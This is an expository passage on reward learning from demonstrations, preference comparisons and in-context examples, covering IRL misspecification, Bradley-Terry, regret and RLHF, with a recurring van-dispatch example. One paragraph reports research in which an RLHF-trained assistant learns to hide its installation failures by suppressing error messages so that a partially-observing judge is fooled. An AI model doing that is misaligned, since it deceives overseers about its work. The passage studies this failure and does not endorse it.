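Knowing how a decision-maker reaches a choice can also help identify the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her full house beats anything he could hold except four tens, but he is betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he would probably win. The call alone fits both explanations, but knowing whether she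 estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner would distinguish them. To use this evidence, an observer has to know what each part of her decision procedure refers to, which is easy for a labelled computer program and very hard for a brain.

### The cost of a wrong model

Any model of human error will be wrong somewhere. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) calculate how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model is wrong but data is unlimited. They measure this distance on a scale from 0 to 1. Two rewards that rank all policies in the same order are at distance 0, and a reward and its exact opposite are at distance 1.

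A wrong temperature causes no error on this scale because it only rescales the reward, as Skalse and Abate (2022) had already proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But a mistake in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5 or more.

The van that moves between the north and south banks is an example. Suppose the dispatcher's discount factor is 0.9, but the firm assumes 0.89. Consider a deposit of D points on the south bank, where sending the van there subtracts 0.89D from the reward, each further hour there adds 0.11D, and bringing it back adds D. These terms cancel out at a discount factor of 0.89, but at 0.9 they leave a bonus of 0.01D for every hour that ends on the south bank. The log doesn't limit D, so the algorithm could choose 10 or 100. At D = 10, the bonus is 0.1 points and the best plan is still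 to keep the van in the north, but at D = 100, the bonus is 1 point and the best plan is to send the van south for good.

The firm can limit the damage if it knows roughly how large the rewards are. If every reward in the example must be between -10 and 10 points, D can't exceed about 10. Skalse and Abate agree that some of their results may not apply to a restricted reward class, but warn that the class must still contain the true reward.

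They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward, for the softmax model and any other in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, and every finite log contains such errors. This is compatible with the 1/n rate, which holds for one fixed set of weights with enough data, because the negative result covers all rewards at once. If the dispatcher's penalty for waiting is 0.139 points a minute, a hundred calls leave no real doubt that she dislikes it. If it is 0.001, her choices are almost random, and the estimate needs about 160,000 calls to be two standard errors from zero. Her log would be the same if she had strong aims but chose very carelessly.

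These are worst cases, and a wrong model can still be useful to someone who can check its output. Rawat and Rust describe the largest published application they know of, in which engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Real drivers are surely not softmax experts, but the engineers could compare the recommended routes with the routes people took. A claim about what a person ultimately wants can't be checked this way.

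### Separating what she wants from what she believes

A dispatcher can also make the right choices for her aims, given what she believes, but be misinformed. Suppose the log shows that she is indifferent between a van 20 minutes away on her own side of the river and a van that would take 12 minutes over the bridge. If she knows the true times, she must dislike the bridge as much as eight minutes of waiting. If she thinks the second van would also take 20 minutes, she doesn't dislike the bridge at all. Software that respects her aims should avoid the bridge in the first case and use it freely in the second.

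Economists treat this as part of the identification problem. In the models that Rawat and Rust review, behaviour results from a reward function, a discount factor and beliefs about where each action leads. For 100 situations and four actions, the beliefs alone can involve about 40,000 numbers, far more than the 300 available from the log. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true frequencies. They then estimate those frequencies from data, which leaves only the reward and the discount factor unknown. An analyst who made this assumption about the dispatcher would mistake a false belief about the bridge for a dislike of it.

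When an expert's aim is clear, an analyst can instead infer the expert's beliefs from her choices. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis in which the situation is the score and the action is the direction of the serve. The researchers assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With that reward fixed, and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they can infer from the serves how the player thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. No rules define a dispatcher's reward as they do a tennis player's, but the firm could ask her how long she thinks the bridge takes.

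### What several imperfect demonstrators can give

A firm with several dispatchers may know something about how good each one is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses such knowledge in place of a model of errors. The firm states the most that each dispatcher could fall short of the best possible result, and the method keeps every reward function under which each dispatcher's shortfall is within the stated limit.

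Suppose a trainee chooses among three vans on every call, sending the first van 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The rewards for the three vans are non-negative and add up to one, and the firm declares that he falls short of the best possible average reward by at most 0.2. A reward of one for the first van and nothing for the others fits this limit, since he falls short by exactly 0.2. A reward of one for the third van does not, because he would fall short by 0.9. The limit rules out the reversed explanation that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument allowed, but only because the firm has assumed that he is fairly good at his job.

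A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set of surviving rewards if he spends enough time on combinations of situation and action that nobody else has tried and his declared limit is low enough. If the others have covered 50 combinations and he spends a fifth of his time outside them, a limit below 0.004 is sufficient. This is less strict than it sounds because Kim and colleagues scale the rewards to add up to one over all combinations, so with 400 combinations the average reward is 0.0025.

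They prove two guarantees about the best policy, which none of the demonstrators followed. The first is that if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best policy's pattern of situations and actions, and the demonstrators' limits are low, the best policy does nearly as well as possible under every surviving reward. The second requires, for every seriously wrong reward, a demonstrator who has nearly used up his limit under a correct reward and would exceed it under the wrong one. It doesn't require anyone to come close to the best policy.

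Maximum-entropy methods lack these guarantees, even with a separate temperature for each demonstrator. They tend to assign high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared bad habits. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which the error of such a method stays fixed while the upper bound on their own method's error shrinks towards zero. Methods that learn from a ranking of the demonstrators can fail in the same way.

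The reward that values every action equally remains in this set too, so the firm still needs another rule for choosing a reward from it. The declared limits must also be true. If the firm overrates one dispatcher, it may discard the correct reward, and adding demonstrators cannot restore it because they can only shrink the set.

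## Using preference comparisons alongside demonstrations

Before the dispatcher retires, the firm could show her two records of how the same afternoon might have gone and ask which she prefers. Her answer is a preference comparison. Developers of language models collect many such comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two replies, a reward model learns from their choices to score replies, and developers then train the language model to earn high scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that comparing two replies is often much easier for people than writing an ideal one.

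### Turning choices into scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each record has a total reward G, and the probability that the dispatcher prefers record 1 to record 2 is

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂)/λ)).

This is the softmax expert again, with temperature λ, choosing between two records instead of four vans. If the firm knows the share p of her answers that favour record 1, it can work backwards to the gap:

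G₁ − G₂ = λ ln(p/(1 − p)).

Unlimited comparisons give p for every pair, and therefore every difference in total reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a 2024 paper by Lang, Foote and colleagues, restates the general result from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the answers determine the total reward of every possible trajectory, up to one constant added to all of them. If the firm doesn't know λ, the scale of the rewards is also undetermined. Neither the constant nor the scale affects which policy is best.

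The method depends on her being inconsistent. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a choice between a gamble, equally likely to win 11 points or lose 10, and a safe option worth nothing. A judge who always picks the higher total ranks the win first, the safe option second and the loss last. She would give the same ranking if the win were worth 9, although the gamble would then lose points on average. Only the frequency of her mistakes shows how large the gaps between the outcomes are, as with her choice of vans.

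### Questions that demonstrations left open

Comparisons can settle several questions about the dispatcher's preferences that her behaviour could not. Adding five points for an early courier and subtracting five for a late one left her choices unchanged, but it changes the difference in score between a record with an early courier and one with a late courier by ten points. Comparing a wet shift with a dry one could also show whether she likes working in the rain, which demonstrations from any number of experts could not.

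The van that moves between the north and south banks is a third case, since a reward with a 10-point deposit on the south bank and a reward without one fit its log equally well. Suppose the firm shows her two one-hour records, the first with the van staying in the north and the second with it crossing. Without the deposit, the totals differ by 1.39 points and she picks the first record 80 per cent of the time. With the deposit, they differ by 10.39 points and she picks it 99.997 per cent of the time. The firm could learn from a few dozen answers which forecast for the closed lane to believe, without having to close the lane.

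Some ambiguity remains. If she compares only whole shifts, her choices can't distinguish between rewards that give every shift the same total but divide it differently among the calls. Under the flat rate, "nearest" and "cheapest" also rank every pair of logged shifts the same way. The firm could tell these two rules apart by inventing a record that includes a bridge toll, provided her judgement on paper matches what she would do at work.

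### When the judge sees only part of the outcome

Suppose the records show that a driver arrived on time, but not whether he broke the speed limit. The dispatcher believes that nine in ten punctual drivers obeyed it. Her comparisons then depend only on 0.9 times the value of a lawful trip plus 0.1 times the value of a speeding one. This average is 9 if the values are 10 and 0, but also if they are 0 and 90, so even unlimited comparisons can't show whether she prefers lawful trips or speeding ones.

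Lang and colleagues prove the general version, which assumes the firm knows exactly what the judge believes on seeing each record. Even then, her answers can't rule out a change to the total rewards that averages to zero under her beliefs for every record she might see. In some problems no such change is possible, so her answers determine the totals as before. In others, the rewards consistent with her answers include some whose best policy would be very bad for her.

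Standard RLHF doesn't model the judge's beliefs, so it trains for whatever looks best to her. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. If the judge takes an empty log as a good sign, the assistant learns to hide its failures. In another, the judge is suspicious, and the assistant learns to produce long logs that she would rather not read. In four simulated tests, the standard method never found the best policy. A method that modelled the judge's beliefs correctly found it three times, though in one of those cases the theory predicted remaining ambiguity and the researchers attributed the success to luck. If the firm has the drivers' speeds, showing them to the dispatcher would be a more reliable fix.

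### Summed reward or regret

So far, G has been the sum of the rewards within a record. Most RLHF research makes this assumption, but Knox and colleagues think people don't compare records this way. In their example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has lost no reward yet, so its sum is higher, but most people would say the second driver did better.

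They propose that people judge a record by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. When every action has a certain outcome,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)),

where V is the most reward obtainable from a position onwards. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, with minus the regret in place of G.

Preferences based on summed reward can fail to distinguish two opposite aims. If a vehicle loses one point for every step until it reaches its destination, the best plan is the shortest route. If it gains one point per step instead, the best plan is never to arrive. Two unfinished records of two steps each, one heading towards the destination and one away from it, both total −2 under the first reward and +2 under the second, so a judge who adds up rewards chooses at random in either case. Adding a constant to the reward for every step never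 changes this judge's preferences between records of the same length. A judge who goes by regret can tell the aims apart. Under the first reward, the record heading away has a regret of 4, because the vehicle takes two steps in the wrong direction and needs two more to undo them. With λ = 1, she therefore picks the other record 98 per cent of the time. Under the second reward, neither direction is a mistake, so she chooses at random.

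This is consistent with the earlier result, which assumes that all trajectories have the same length. When lengths vary, comparing a finished five-step trip with a finished ten-step trip would also answer the question.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret always identify the best policies, even if the judge makes no mistakes and the discount factor is unknown. But judging by regret removes all the information that comparisons had added to demonstrations. The deposit on the south bank doesn't change the regret of any record. An early courier and a late one follow from the same decision, so they have the same regret, and a well-run wet shift has no more regret than a well-run dry one. A firm that wants software for present conditions is therefore safer with a judge who compares by regret, while a firm worried about the closed lane needs one who adds up rewards.

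Knox and colleagues tested whether summed reward or regret better predicts people's preferences. They taught 50 people the rewards in a simulated delivery task and collected 1,812 comparisons from them. The regret model predicted these choices better, with a log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the choice a person actually made, so both models left most of the variation unexplained. The regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often when trained on 18 to 90 comparisons, but both models always did so with 181 or more.

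An engineer might instead try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this in the same kind of task:

- Displaying each record's summed reward or regret moved people's answers towards whichever figure they saw. In practice nobody has these figures, since they require the true reward.
- Training people to calculate one of the two also worked. When people then moved to a new task, though, the training carried over for summed reward but not for regret, which participants found tiring.
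- Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small shift towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant shift towards regret.

The groups in the last two tests had only nine or ten people each. People who had learned to add up rewards followed that model more faithfully than the control group, but the reward functions learned from their answers were worse. The researchers attribute this to the identification problem above. They suggest collecting both kinds of answer, since one shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it and the other shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

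The dispute matters less for chatbots at present, because people usually compare single replies and not long chains of decisions.

### When no single score fits

Suppose the firm asks three dispatchers about plans A, B and C. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores reproduces these majorities. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to such data gives the scores that match it most closely, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If the three pairs appear equally often, all three plans get the same score. If the firm asks about A and B more often than the other pairs, A scores higher than B. Collecting more answers makes the scores more precise, but they still can't reproduce all three majorities.

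A good fit can mislead too. Some developers take the preferred reply from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model. When the two replies are drawn independently for the same prompt, the formula fits perfectly, and the score it recovers is the logarithm of how many times likelier the strong model is than the weak one to write that reply. If the strong model uses bullet points twice as often and nothing else differs, a reply with bullet points scores 0.69.

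A coin-toss answer is also ambiguous. The dispatcher may find two shifts equally good, or may be unable to rank them because one has much shorter waits and the other much less overtime. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the expert answer "incomparable" in the second case. Existing methods usually discard such answers or treat them as ties. Their model learns a separate score for each aim, but the engineer has to know how many aims there are. They also prove that fitting any model of this kind is a non-convex problem, so an optimizer can settle on a wrong answer, which convexity prevents when fitting Bradley-Terry scores.

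### How much one answer can tell

An answer to "which is better?" provides at most one bit of information. Nine answers can separate at most 512 possibilities, so picking out one of 1,000 candidate rewards takes at least 10. A demonstrated choice among K actions provides at most log₂ K bits, so choosing one of four vans for a call provides at most two. In principle, five calls could provide as much information as ten comparisons, and a forty-call shift could provide 80 bits.

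Few answers provide as much information as these limits allow. A call provides none if every candidate reward predicts the same van, and a comparison provides none if they all agree on it. Inconsistency also greatly reduces the information in her answers. The table assumes that the firm asks ideal questions and that her answers favour the better record by the split shown.

| Split of her answers | Most bits per answer | Answers to pick out one of 1,000 rewards, at least about | Repeats to tell the split from indifference |
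|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 73 to 27 | 0.16 | 63 | 13 |
| 55 to 45 | 0.007 | 1,400 | 270 |

The last column gives the number of times one question must be repeated for at least an even chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. For the 55:45 split, the excess over one half is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.5/√n. Their ratio must reach 1.645, so n is about 270. An 80 per cent chance of passing requires about 620 repeats. Asking one dispatcher the same question 270 times would not be useful, because she would remember her earlier answers. Reward models avoid this problem by pooling answers to different questions that share features.

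### Coverage decides what the count is worth

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that the error in the weights after n comparisons is of order √(d/n), so the squared error is of order d/n, as it was for rewards estimated from demonstrations. The features of a language model are the numbers it computes internally for a prompt and reply. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 would take about 410,000 comparisons for LLaMA 7B and 1.2 million for GPT-3. The actual number may be much lower, because meaningful prompts and replies usually vary in far fewer directions than the model has features.

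This error is also weighted by how much the compared pairs differ in each direction. To get a guarantee for the policy, Zhu and colleagues multiply √(d/n) by a factor that depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy's choices. As with the rare bridge toll, a feature that differs in only one pair in a hundred can raise the number of comparisons needed a hundredfold. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this dependence on coverage. With no coverage at all, even unlimited data may not identify the best policy. For example, if the dispatcher never compares a morning plan with an evening plan, and the two kinds of plan share no features, no number of comparisons within each kind will show whether the best morning plan beats the best evening plan.

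Thin coverage also causes errors when a policy always picks the highest-scoring reply, because a reply that appeared in a single comparison and won it by luck can get the highest score. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible actions in which this kind of policy falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. A policy that lowers the scores of poorly covered actions has a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

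If the firm only needs the right ranking, it can tolerate errors in the scores that are smaller than the gaps between them. In their first paper, Pukdee and colleagues therefore say the number of comparisons a ranking takes depends on the margin, or the size of the gaps, and on connectivity, or how well the comparisons link all the options together. Wide gaps help with the ranking but not with measuring the gaps, because when one option in a pair always wins, the answers don't show how much better it is.

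### Picking the best of several replies

A common way to widen the gaps is to draw N replies from a model, have a judge pick the best and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derive the reward learned from such data. In the simplest version, the rejected reply is a fresh draw from the same model. If no single reply is common, a reply that beats a share F of the model's output gets a score close to (N − 1) ln F, plus a constant. For example, suppose one reply beats 90 per cent of the output and another beats half. With N = 2, their scores differ by 0.59, and the reward model gives the better one a 64 per cent chance of winning. With N = 16, they differ by 8.8, and the chance is more than 99.9 per cent. The two replies are ranked correctly in both cases, but the size of the gap between them depends on the developer's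 choice of N.

A larger N also reduces connectivity, because almost every comparison then involves a reply near the top, and middling replies are rarely compared with each other. In a simulation, a large N gave the best accuracy when data was scarce. With 8,192 or more comparisons, N = 2 did at least as well, and with 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to 10 per cent.

With real prompts and an existing reward model in place of the human judge, 2,048 comparisons at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 at N = 2. Picking one of 16 options carries at most four bits and picking one of two carries at most one, so the maximum is 8,192 bits in both cases. The match may be a coincidence, since training used only the winner and one loser from each comparison.

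A larger N saves work when the judge can pick a winner from the whole set at a glance, as with images. If the judge has to compare replies in pairs, finding the best of N takes N − 1 comparisons, the number of matches in a knockout tournament. Pukdee and colleagues give the figure as log₂ N, which is the number of rounds. With N = 16, finding 2,048 winners would therefore take 30,720 pairwise judgements, nearly four times as many as the N = 2 dataset. The larger N also requires twice as many generated replies in this example.

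The quality of the replies matters as well as their number. For a reward model meant to separate harmful replies from acceptable ones, adding more low-scoring replies to the pool improved accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Comparisons among excellent replies provide little information about the boundary between acceptable and harmful ones.

### Dividing a budget between the two

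Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments to find the best mix of demonstrations and comparisons. They used language models of up to 8 billion parameters and budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. The tasks were summarising, giving helpful answers, following instructions and school mathematics. They trained the models on demonstrations first and then on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

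With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the best mix shifted towards comparisons, often three for every demonstration. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples that were 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 that were 75% demonstrations.

Training on comparisons alone worked poorly, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often replied with a bare answer, and even after 10,000 comparisons it did not reliably set out its working in the required format. Using under 10 per cent of the budget for demonstrations before the comparison stage raised scores on the mathematics test by 15 to 20 per cent. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that the starting model needs to be roughly right because the comparison stage penalises moving far from it.

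These results are based on equal prices for demonstrations and comparisons. When another language model produced the mathematics data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011, which favours comparisons further. When people produce the data, either could be more expensive. A dispatcher's log costs almost nothing because she was doing the job anyway, whereas her comparisons take time she could spend on calls.

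An engineer can also fit a single reward function to both demonstrations and comparisons. Zhu and colleagues note that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning models a demonstration as a choice among all possible trajectories, using the same formula that models a comparison as a choice between two. The engineer can therefore add the two log losses and fit one set of weights, with a separate λ for each source in case the expert is more careful comparing options at a desk than acting on a busy shift.

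The repair firm's log already covers ordinary calls, so comparisons are most useful for situations where the log has few examples, such as the toll, which affected one call in a hundred. If every question the firm asks her involves the toll and a similarly close choice, it would learn as much about how the toll affects her decisions from 200 questions, perhaps an afternoon's work, as from 20,000 logged calls.

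## Teaching a policy with a few examples in a prompt

The repair firm could avoid training a model by pasting a few lines of the dispatcher's log into a language model's prompt, adding a new call and asking which van to send. Large language models often continue such a pattern correctly after a handful of examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

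Three or four examples in a prompt can be enough to specify a policy, whereas behaviour cloning needed about 140 trajectories to choose among 1,000 candidate rules in the earlier worked count. The usual explanation is that the model learned many tasks during training, and the examples only indicate which of them the user wants.

### Choosing among tasks from training

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) argue that a language model can infer the hidden task shared by the examples in a prompt in the same way that it infers the kind of document it is processing. Documents usually keep to one subject, so inferring the kind of document helps the model predict the next word. Xie and colleagues prove that this works when the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes driven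 by an unseen state. Two types of neural network trained on a small artificial dataset of this kind also learned from examples in the prompt.

Jiang (2023) drops the Markov assumption in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. If each of two independent messages alone leaves a 10 per cent chance of mistaking the writer's intention, then under the theory the chance after both is 1 per cent. That figure is too low if the 90 per cent confidence came from the prior and both messages fit two intentions equally well, in which case the confidence after both is still 90 per cent.

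The Bayesian account assumes that the intended task appeared in the model's training, that the examples are independent of each other once the task is fixed, and that some of them distinguish the task from other candidate tasks. It also assumes that the network combines the evidence roughly according to Bayes' rule.

### Working out the odds

Suppose the firm wants "cheapest", but before seeing any examples the model treats "nearest" as 100 times as plausible. Bayes' rule says that each example multiplies the odds by a ratio:

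new odds = old odds × P(example | cheapest) / P(example | nearest).

An ordinary call under the flat rate has a ratio of 1, so any number of them leaves the odds at 1 to 100.

The two rules pick different vans for a call with a bridge toll. Suppose 5 per cent of the examples are wrong, and a wrong example always shows the van the other rule would pick. If the dispatcher sent the cheaper van, the example has a probability of 0.95 under "cheapest" and 0.05 under "nearest", a ratio of 19. The table gives the odds on "cheapest" after several such calls, for two starting odds.

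| Toll calls in the prompt | Starting at 1 to 100 | Starting at 1 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5.3 | 1 to 53,000 |
| 2 | 3.6 to 1 | 1 to 2,800 |
| 3 | 69 to 1 | 1 to 146 |
| 4 | 1,300 to 1 | 1 to 7.7 |
| 5 | 25,000 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 6 | 470,000 to 1 | 47 to 1 |

The same three examples that are plenty in the middle column are far too few in the right-hand one. When a model picks up a task from three examples, much of its success comes from its prior. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds against the correct policy, so three more examples make up for a prior 10,000 times worse. But if the prior is zero, no number of examples is enough.

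These figures assume the toll calls in the prompt are all correct. A wrong call divides the odds by 19. The chance that at least one of three is wrong is 14 per cent, and if exactly one is wrong, the odds end at 1 to 5.3. More vans help because a slip is then less likely to match the rival rule's choice. With four vans and slips spread evenly over the other three, each correct toll call multiplies the odds by 57.

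The firm also has to find the toll calls. If one line in a hundred is a toll call, the firm will have to read about 300 random lines of the log, on average, to find three.

### How closely models follow the calculation

In an early test of this, *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) had models label sentences X or Y. Each sentence had two features, such as whether its subject was human and whether it was set indoors. Only one feature determined the label, and the models were not told which. Each model received 720 prompts of 20 examples and predicted every label before seeing it. The researchers compared the models' scores with those of human participants and of an ideal learner, which guesses until the examples show which feature determines the label and then makes no mistakes. If the two features vary independently, there is only a 3 per cent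 chance that six examples will fail to show which one matters.

The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, beat the human participants, but every model fell well short of the ideal learner. An older model that had not been trained on human feedback did much worse. After Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned it on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks, it matched text-davinci-002 on the two held-out tasks. Fine-tuning it on similar but unambiguous prompts did not improve its performance.

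People's priors also affected their answers. In another test, participants saw one example of each label and an instruction with the key words blanked out, so they had to guess. They scored about 50 per cent on most tasks, but 100 per cent when the hidden feature was whether the sentence contained a negation, presumably because that seemed the obvious thing to look for.

Newer models still depend on which examples they get. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. Washington and New York are both reasonable answers, since Tokyo and Paris are each both the capital and the largest city. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul makes New York the clear answer, because those cities are the largest in their countries but not the capitals.

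In one test, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, had to name the sport associated with a country. When the examples in the prompt fitted several rules, it got 27 per cent right with two examples, 27 per cent with four and 20 per cent with eight. With the same numbers of examples chosen to point to one rule, it got 42, 54 and 60 per cent.

A more controlled test used small networks trained to tell apart addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 17. The example "0 and 0 give 0" fits all three operations, so it doesn't help distinguish them. When every example was informative, the networks' error fell from 50 per cent after one example to 1.4 per cent after 16. When only a quarter were informative, the error fell from 66 to 29 per cent. An exact Bayesian calculation needs far fewer examples. After four informative ones, it assigns 0.03 per cent probability to the wrong operations, while the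 networks still had an error of 18 per cent.

There is also direct evidence that language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent examples shouldn't matter, but *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) points out that reordering them can change a model's predictions. It concludes that models can't be exactly Bayesian, though their predictions may still stay close to a Bayesian reference on average. The 69 to 1 figure above can therefore help a firm choose which examples to include, but it poorly predicts how often the model will be right. A firm should at least try its examples in several orders.

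Unrelated examples can change how a model interprets a question. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a badly worded Russian question about how long crows incubate their eggs. With no examples, the model gave the number of eggs. With one example, about the year of Pushkin's birth, it answered in terms of the breeding season, and with two it gave the incubation time.

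### Rules that contradict what the model knows

In *MatheMagic*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic in nine ways, for instance by making the plus sign mean multiplication, swapping two digits or adding a constant to every result. Models had to infer the new rule from worked examples. About a fifth of the answers matched those of ordinary arithmetic, which explains the models' scores when they were given no examples.

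| Model | No examples | 8 | 64 | 512 | Rule stated, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% | 73% | 83% | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20% | 41% | 47% | 51% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 40% | 44% | 47% | 71% |

The last column shows that the two weaker models could usually apply a rule once they were told it, so much of their trouble lay in settling on the rule. Extra training in mathematics made this worse. With 64 examples, a general 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 35 per cent, while the mathematics-trained version scored 20 per cent, no better than ordinary arithmetic would score.

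A low prior can't fully explain these results. If each correct example multiplies a rule's odds by 19, eight would raise them from one in a billion to 17 to 1 in its favour. Yet Qwen2.5 72B often fell back on ordinary arithmetic after 512 examples when the rule swapped or reversed digits. Those rules seem to be effectively missing from the set the model can choose from.

If the dispatcher can state her rule, the firm should put it in the prompt. "Send the cheapest van, counting tolls" may teach the policy better than hundreds of log lines. The wording should also be consistent. Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B examples of addition written with a multiplication sign. The predictions became steadier as examples accumulated when the sign was always the same, but remained erratic even with 50 examples when it varied from one to the next. In their theory, a misleading label that stays the same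 counts as evidence against the intended rule only once, while a new label in every example adds more evidence against it each time.

Splitting a task into steps can help when the model cannot select the whole rule. Tong and colleagues trained a small model on six-digit addition and tested it on seven digits. It did better with a plan that broke each sum into six-digit and one-digit additions than when it answered directly, but worse with a plan that still required seven-digit additions.

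### What training tasks and prompt examples each contribute

In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) split a model's average squared error exactly into two parts. One part comes from uncertainty about which task the user has in mind, which more training can't resolve. The other comes from the model making poor use of the examples in its prompt, which adding examples can't fully fix. They study a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learns to predict numbers by training on N prompts, each with its own task and p examples.

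One part of the error, the Bayes gap, measures how far the network's predictions are from the best ones possible given the same prompt. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is at most

approximation error + m/(pN) + 1/N,

where m is the number of features the network learns. The approximation error shrinks as m grows. Take m = 100, p = 50 and N = 10,000. The last two terms then come to 0.0002 + 0.0001 = 0.0003. Doubling the examples in each training prompt lowers the sum to 0.0002, while doubling the number of training tasks lowers it to 0.00015. However long the training prompts are, the 1/N term stays, much as extra demonstrations in one kitchen couldn't replace a second kitchen.

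The rest of the error is what a perfect Bayesian would still get wrong after seeing the prompt. It doesn't depend on the network, and only prompt examples reduce it. With more examples, uncertainty about the type of task falls exponentially, as in the odds calculation, while uncertainty about the details within that type falls more slowly. A few toll calls could show that the dispatcher weighs minutes against pounds, but halving the error in the estimate of how many pounds a minute is worth to her would typically take four times as many calls.

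The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes another result, which bounds the error by the logarithm of the number of component tasks, divided by the length of the prompt. This bound has the same form as the log M/N bound for behaviour cloning.

Wakayama and Suzuki assume that the new task comes from the same mixture as the training tasks. If the inputs in the prompt differ from those in training, the Bayes gap can grow in proportion to the difference. Their theorem also covers only single predictions, so it doesn't account for how one bad decision can lead a policy into unfamiliar situations.

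### Learning one person's preferences

A few examples can also convey what a particular person likes, if the model has already learned how tastes vary. *P-GenRM* (2026) trains a reward model to predict which of two replies a user will prefer, given some of that user's earlier choices. The model was right 60, 65, 73 and 73 per cent of the time with one, two, three and four earlier choices respectively, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Three choices between two replies carry at most three bits, enough to sort people into eight groups. Anything more specific in the predictions has to come from the other users in the training data.

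Without that preparation, the same approach can fail. *FaST* (2025) put all of a user's recorded preferences into the prompts of two small general-purpose models, and the models' predictions were close to chance. The paper attributes this to the format, which required the model to answer with the number of the preferred reply. A much simpler model, with one adjustable weight for each feature of a reply, kept its accuracy on one dataset with as few as 16 examples.

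*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) makes the prior explicit. Its method learns the types of student from completed tutoring sessions, then updates its estimate of each new student as they choose between answers in different teaching styles. The students in the dataset are simulated.

A few choices may be too narrow a sample to capture a person's values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses a 57-item questionnaire to score 19 values. Replies were closer to the user's priorities when the prompt contained only the values relevant to the question than when it contained the whole profile.

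A model trained on the decisions of many dispatchers might therefore work out which of them this one resembles after three comparisons. It would still miss a habit unique to her, such as never sending a particular driver to a particular customer, unless an example showed it.

### Demonstrations in a robot's prompt

Robots can also take demonstrations as a prompt, but a single recording takes up thousands of tokens, the units in which a transformer processes its input. *JEDI* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) compresses each demonstration separately so that a transformer policy can use 16 at once. It trains the compressor to keep information that helps predict the next stage of the robot's own attempt.

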